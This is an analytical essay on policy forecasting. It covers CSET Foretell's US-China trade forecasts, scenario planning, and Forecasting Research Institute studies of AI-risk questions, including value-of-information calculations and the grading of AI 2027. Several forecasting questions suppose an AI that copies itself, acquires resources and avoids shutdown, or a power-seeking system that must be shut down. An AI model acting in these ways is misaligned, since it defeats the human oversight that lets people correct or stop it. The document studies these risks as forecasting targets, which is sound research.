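The crowd expected trade with China to stay well below its old trend, but was badly wrong about 2021. The table's projections follow from the gaps that Page and colleagues report, and the actual totals are from the US Census Bureau.

| Year | Crowd's forecast in *Future Indices* | Projection from past data | Actual trade in goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $491 billion | $622 billion | $560 billion |
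| 2021 | $505 billion | $647 billion | About $656 billion |

For 2020, the crowd was $69 billion too low and the projection $62 billion too high. The crowd did a little better on its mean forecast of $510 billion, which CSET later used to score it. For 2021, the projection was only about $9 billion off, while the crowd missed by about $150 billion. The actual departure from trend was close to zero, slightly toward more trade.

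Forecasters were slow to correct this. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021) gives a later mean forecast of $524 billion for 2021, still far too low. It also records a question about 2022 that stayed open until November 2021, when most of the 2021 recovery was visible. The crowd gave a 56% chance to a total between $525 billion and $650 billion and only 30% to the range above it, where the 2022 total fell.

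Trade was an unusually bad case. According to CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, the crowd beat the projection on 50% of metrics, lost on 19% and roughly tied on 31%. This is encouraging, although those percentages could come from as few as 16 metrics. They also measure only the accuracy of individual forecasts, and a cluster can fail even if its forecasts are accurate. Trade recovered in 2021 while American tariffs on Chinese goods stayed in place and relations remained poor. A perfect forecast of trade would therefore have lowered the tensions index from 0.6 to about 0.4 when few observers thought that tensions were easing.

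In 2025, the world looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. The United States and China fought a tariff war, and Good Judgment Open's *What will be the value of US exports to China* shows American exports to China falling from $33.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to between $22 billion and $26 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The AI industry was booming. Economic and security aims collided, for example when the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again that summer. The predicted rift between the Defense Department and the AI industry was less apparent, since the department gave several leading AI companies large contracts.

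Page and colleagues therefore had the right scenario among their two favourites. The method probably deserves little credit for this, because tensions were already rising in 2020, two of the three scenarios had them rising further, and the cluster did not yet include the questions meant to distinguish those two.

### Objections from scenario planners and storytellers

Many scenario planners prefer not to attach probabilities to their scenarios. The National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016) distinguishes forecasting, which tries to predict discrete events, from foresight, which helps decision-makers think through uncertainty. On this view, a scenario is useful because it makes people consider something they had ignored, and they may ignore it again once someone labels it 10% likely. Scoblic gives an example of how scenarios can help without probabilities.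 When the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Americans assumed it had knowingly attacked a civilian plane. He thinks officials who had practised imagining several explanations for a rival's behaviour would be less prone to such mistakes, though he calls this a hypothesis that needs testing.

Supporters of probabilities reply that governments have to set priorities. Tetlock made this point at the seminar against the writer Nassim Taleb, who recommends making systems robust to unpredictable shocks. Tetlock said that robustness costs money and that nobody can have a contingency plan for everything. Scenario planners also already make rough probability judgments, as CSET's team did when it dropped its fourth scenario. The reply is persuasive for indicator questions, because forecasting trade or troop movements leaves the scenarios intact. It is weaker for the scenarios themselves,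 because RAND's four Chinas are sketches and China in 2050 may match none of them. An analyst who divides 100% among the four rules out the surprises that scenario planning is meant to prepare for. A fifth category, "none of these", would help, but it is hard to write indicators for it.

Seminar participants also discussed whether policymakers need stories. W. Daniel Hillis compared separate forecasts to dots of colour and said he would rather have the whole picture a forecaster had in mind. Stewart Brand, who had worked in scenario planning, had come to think that "narratives always mislead" because people are too fond of them. Tetlock suspected that the reasoning behind good forecasts was often rather dull. For example, a superforecaster asked whether an African leader will still be in power in three years might look up how long such leaders usually last and adjust for recent unrest.

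The political scientist Robert Axelrod described how President Jimmy Carter's advisers used stories when they debated whether to send troops to rescue the American hostages in Iran. They cited about eight earlier hostage crises. Almost every adviser relied on a case from his own experience, and nobody tried to work out what the cases implied together. This supports Kahn's belief that people reason from remembered cases, and also Brand's fear of what happens when they do. A question cluster might keep officials from trusting a convincing scenario too much, but Scoblic and Tetlock cite no experiment in which officials given both a cluster and a scenario judged better than officials given only the scenario.

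### Foretell's successors and use in government

Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that the greatest barrier was organisational, because daily business crowds out thought about the future. Foretell's later history supports this view. In January 2022, CSET handed Foretell over to a larger programme, INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with Cultivate Labs, the company behind the website. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for the laboratory's forecasting platforms. INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in February 2024. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still said the initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND has since closed it and left a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

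The successors kept the practice of breaking a large issue into forecastable parts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* credits this practice to both the 2020 essay and Foretell, and INFER applied it to whether the United States would keep its lead in AI. The latest version is *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus. Project managers first agree on the issue with the officials concerned. Specialists then write scenarios, break them into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions, keeping those whose answers would be most informative. Forecasters' probabilities and reasons go back into the scenarios, and a surprising result prompts a review. Finally, the team briefs policymakers at a point in the planning cycle when they can use the results. The summary of the method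 does not mention trend departure.

There is little evidence that any of this has affected a decision. RAND's archive lets anyone check the crowd's accuracy, but not whether an official acted on a forecast. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, published by fp21, a think tank that studies how governments conduct foreign policy, cites a study of the US intelligence community's own tournament and a similar effort. The study found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts.

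Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) offer some reasons in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*. Earlier American programmes advanced the science but often weren't designed for a particular user, and their benefits were harder to see than those of a new aircraft. Research agencies funded the experiments, but no other agency then took them over. The UK government's Cosmic Bazaar platform, which they consider a success, suggests that these problems are avoidable.

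They also interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts, many of whom had worked in the US government. Most preferred percentages to words such as "likely", which official US standards define as 55% to 80%. The interviewees wanted forecasts in their ordinary intelligence briefings, with the evidence on both sides, and wanted analysts who disagreed with the crowd to explain why. One wanted to know what was "dampening the likelihood" as well as what was raising it. A trend departure of 0.6 would not have given these readers the percentage or the explanation they wanted.

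## Choosing near-term questions about AI progress and risk

When Tetlock met Open Philanthropy in 2016, he suggested a small question cluster about whether AI was advancing quickly enough to disrupt labour markets. The Open Philanthropy notes give two examples of what an observer might expect to see: the AlphaGo program's recent victory at the board game Go, and driverless Ubers by the end of 2017.

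Whether the second event happened depends on what "driverless" means. Uber had carried passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh since September 2016, but with an employee at the wheel, ready to take over. On a strict reading, it did not happen. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. Uber's app first offered rides with nobody at the wheel in October 2023, in Phoenix, using cars from another company, Waymo.

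The missed deadline would have misled an analyst who took it as a sign of slow progress in AI. In June 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind the language models that later learned to write text and computer code. Driving is an unusual job to automate because a single mistake can kill someone, so the indicator depended heavily on safety. It also depended heavily on the fortunes of one company. AlphaGo's victory was a weak indicator because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program could master it and still be useless for office work.

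Neither indicator came with an estimate of how much it should change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, later tried to produce such estimates for questions about AI risk.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on the institute's interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, held between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which was the "ultimate question". The interviewer then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date, such as 2030, and that would raise this estimate a lot if it happened. They repeated this step for two later dates, producing a conditional tree with a revised probability of extinction at each step.

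The interviews lasted about an hour, and the institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions. Interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. A team of writers turned their suggestions into 75 questions and sometimes changed a question's conditions to make the event more likely. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will be depriving many people in some country of basic freedoms. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

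Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it occurred. From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about extinction. If U is extinction and c is the indicator event, the formula is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

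D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a new probability q and an old one p, it equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). VOI is also the improvement a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score on the ultimate question. That score, an alternative to the Brier score, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

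Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so any question will have a low VOI for them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each question's VOI by the VOI of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself, which is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], to get the percentage of maximum VOI.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. Event A has a 20% chance and would raise the risk to 3%. If it does not occur, the risk must fall to 0.5%, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. The divergences are 0.0132 for the rise and 0.0015 for the fall, which gives a VOI of about 0.0039, or 6.9% of the maximum of 0.056. Event B has only a 0.1% chance but would raise the risk to 50%.

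| Measure | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the event occurs | 3% | 50% |
| Risk if it does not | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Mean absolute shift, in percentage points | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mean squared shift, in squared percentage points | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Percentage of maximum VOI | 6.9% | 2.9% |

A scores higher than B on the study's formula and on the mean absolute shift, but B scores higher on the mean squared shift, which equals the expected improvement in a one-outcome Brier score. Replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score, which ACE used, would therefore reverse the ranking. The Evidence Ratio that Karger and colleagues had proposed earlier ignores the probability of the event, and on that measure B would score about 20 times as high as A if forecasters disagreed equally about both.

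### How the questions compared

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Their questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). Their questions with later dates were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

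The highest-scoring question was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, and experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. It scored 6.3% of the maximum. The highest-scoring platform question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. It scored 0.28% of the maximum.

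The 13 questions were not a random sample of the 75. In a first round, the superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five people familiar with the experts' views ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. Eleven of the interview questions went into a longer survey, where the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Two of the eleven were picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings. McCaslin and colleagues later added two questions that the first round had eliminated. One of these got the highest score in the comparison, so the first round may have eliminated other good questions too.

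The random picks scored 0.26% and 0.02%, an average of 0.14%. The ten platform questions averaged about 0.12%. Two questions are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that much of the advantage came from the screening rather than the interviews. The platform questions had no such screening. The institute chose them mainly because many people had answered them, and people answer questions for many reasons, including fun. A fairer test would have had the same superforecasters screen 75 platform questions and then compared the best of each set.

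Single answers also strongly affected the averages. For the question about basic freedoms, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%, bringing the published mean to 3.6%. Without this answer, the advantage of the 2030 questions would fall from nine times to roughly six. Without the top-scoring question, the advantage for later dates would fall from eleven times to between four and five. The interview questions would still be ahead, but by an uncertain margin.

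The superforecasters were also unusual judges because they put the risk at only 0.25% on average. Eleven concerned experts, who averaged 16.8%, answered random subsets of the questions and ranked them quite differently. A platform question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 came third of 13 for the experts and twelfth for the superforecasters. The experts also found the 2030 questions much less informative than the later ones (0.6% of the maximum against 5.9%), which suggests that the argument will be hard to settle soon.

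Like the Evidence Ratio, VOI depends on what forecasters believe, so a question can score well because of a mistaken theory of AI risk. The forecasters found conditional estimates difficult, and their first answers often broke the rules of probability. Their views were also not very stable. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven who answered a further survey raised their estimates of extinction risk roughly fourfold, which took the group's average to 0.94%.

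### Reading four answers together

That further survey addressed how to update when several related events occur, which separate scores cannot show. It covered four high-scoring questions, including the two about basic freedoms and a million deaths. The others were whether AI developers would have to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and whether experts would judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at fairly low cost. The superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the risk of extinction under each.

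The average risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events occurred and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. In the earlier survey, the average factors of increase for the four events taken separately were 13.4, 23.2, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplying them gives a factor of about 1,400, which would turn a risk of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. Extreme answers inflated some of those averages, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that treating the questions in a cluster as independent can lead to very large errors.

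Asking about every combination quickly becomes impractical, because four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers and ten have 1,024. The process took a lot of time even without this step. Eight people rating 13 questions at 20 minutes a question need about 35 hours in total, on top of the interviews and the writing. Experts were willing to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, only one or two finished questions from each interview, and help from language models or paid crowds.

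Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions and the risk of extinction given each answer. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

### Why near-term questions closed so little of the gap

A question that is useful to one person may not help resolve a disagreement between two. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, in the kind of adversarial collaboration Tetlock had recommended to Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, while the 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on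 the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, by 2100.

The skeptics' median estimate of this probability was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of this fall was due to persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

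The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The arithmetic of updating makes a much larger reduction unlikely. Suppose both camps give an event a 20% chance. Each camp's estimates of the risk with and without the event, weighted by those chances, must average to its present estimate. The average gap between the camps in percentage points will therefore stay the same, or grow if one outcome would reverse which camp's estimate is higher. It can shrink only if the camps disagree about how likely the event is. But in the institute's earlier tournament on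 existential risk, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out in its summary that two camps that expected one question to settle their dispute would probably disagree less already.

Much of the dispute was also about timing. Both camps thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. The two camps gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. A question that resolves in 2030 can provide little evidence about which camp is closer on timing.

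Adversarial collaborations in other sciences have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The first resolved forecasts

The earlier tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, including questions on four AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

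| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but the true combined ratio is probably far lower, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than four. The ratio also applies only to views about AI progress, and someone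 can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because experts were even more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Individual members of both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

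The institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. Accuracy on the near-term questions therefore gave no reason to prefer one side's estimates of existential risk. This is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because forecasters' scores also depended on questions about other subjects, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

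### Whether experts are changing their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that began in 2025, lets researchers follow the same people over time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the surveys resemble question clusters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one built around the idea that AI could speed up its own development, with questions on research, hiring and data centres.

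On average, the panel's experts and superforecasters have both raised their forecasts of AI's impact and moved somewhat closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who were surveyed in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Most people's answers changed very little, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

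These figures compare forecasts made at two dates. They don't show whether people updated as much as they should have, because nobody said in advance what would change their forecasts. Such a statement would have been useful in the same survey. By METR's measure, AI in April 2026 could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it came this century. If the experts had said beforehand how a 3-hour result in May would change that date, researchers could have checked whether their next forecasts changed as they had said.

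Question writers should also ask when an event will happen, not just whether it will happen by a deadline. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Since experts already thought this more likely than not, its happening by 2040 would be only mild evidence of rapid progress. It would be much stronger evidence if it happened more than a decade before the deadline.

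The panel has also tried to attach forecasts to written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a post, objected that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. If so, people who expected less had no suitable answer. Members also had to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario. A member who answers 30% for slow progress may be certain that 30% of the panel will choose it, so the answer is not a 30% probability of slow progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers criticised this part of it.

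### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project included numerical predictions so that it could later compare the scenario with events. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

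The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's measure was either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, depending on whether the comparison used the project's forecasting model or a graph the project had published with an error.

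Grades can go out of date quickly. The project graded company valuations as growing at 44% of the predicted speed, but one of the graders later said in a discussion on Second Thoughts (2026) that they were about back on trend. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard, lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It lists only four as behind schedule, but another 13 as "emerging", which could cover both early successes and eventual failures.

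Both exercises compare events with a single story. Using the results as evidence for that story would also require estimating how likely the same results were under a slower scenario. Rapid revenue growth, for example, also fits a future in which AI becomes a very profitable tool and never escapes human control.

The AI Futures Project has a rule for updating its timeline: stretch or compress the rest according to the pace so far. At 65% of the forecast pace, and with an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the rise to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of taking place during 2027. The AI Futures Project treats this as one method among several. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their timelines had lengthened over 2025, but the AI Futures Project's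 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they had since shortened slightly.
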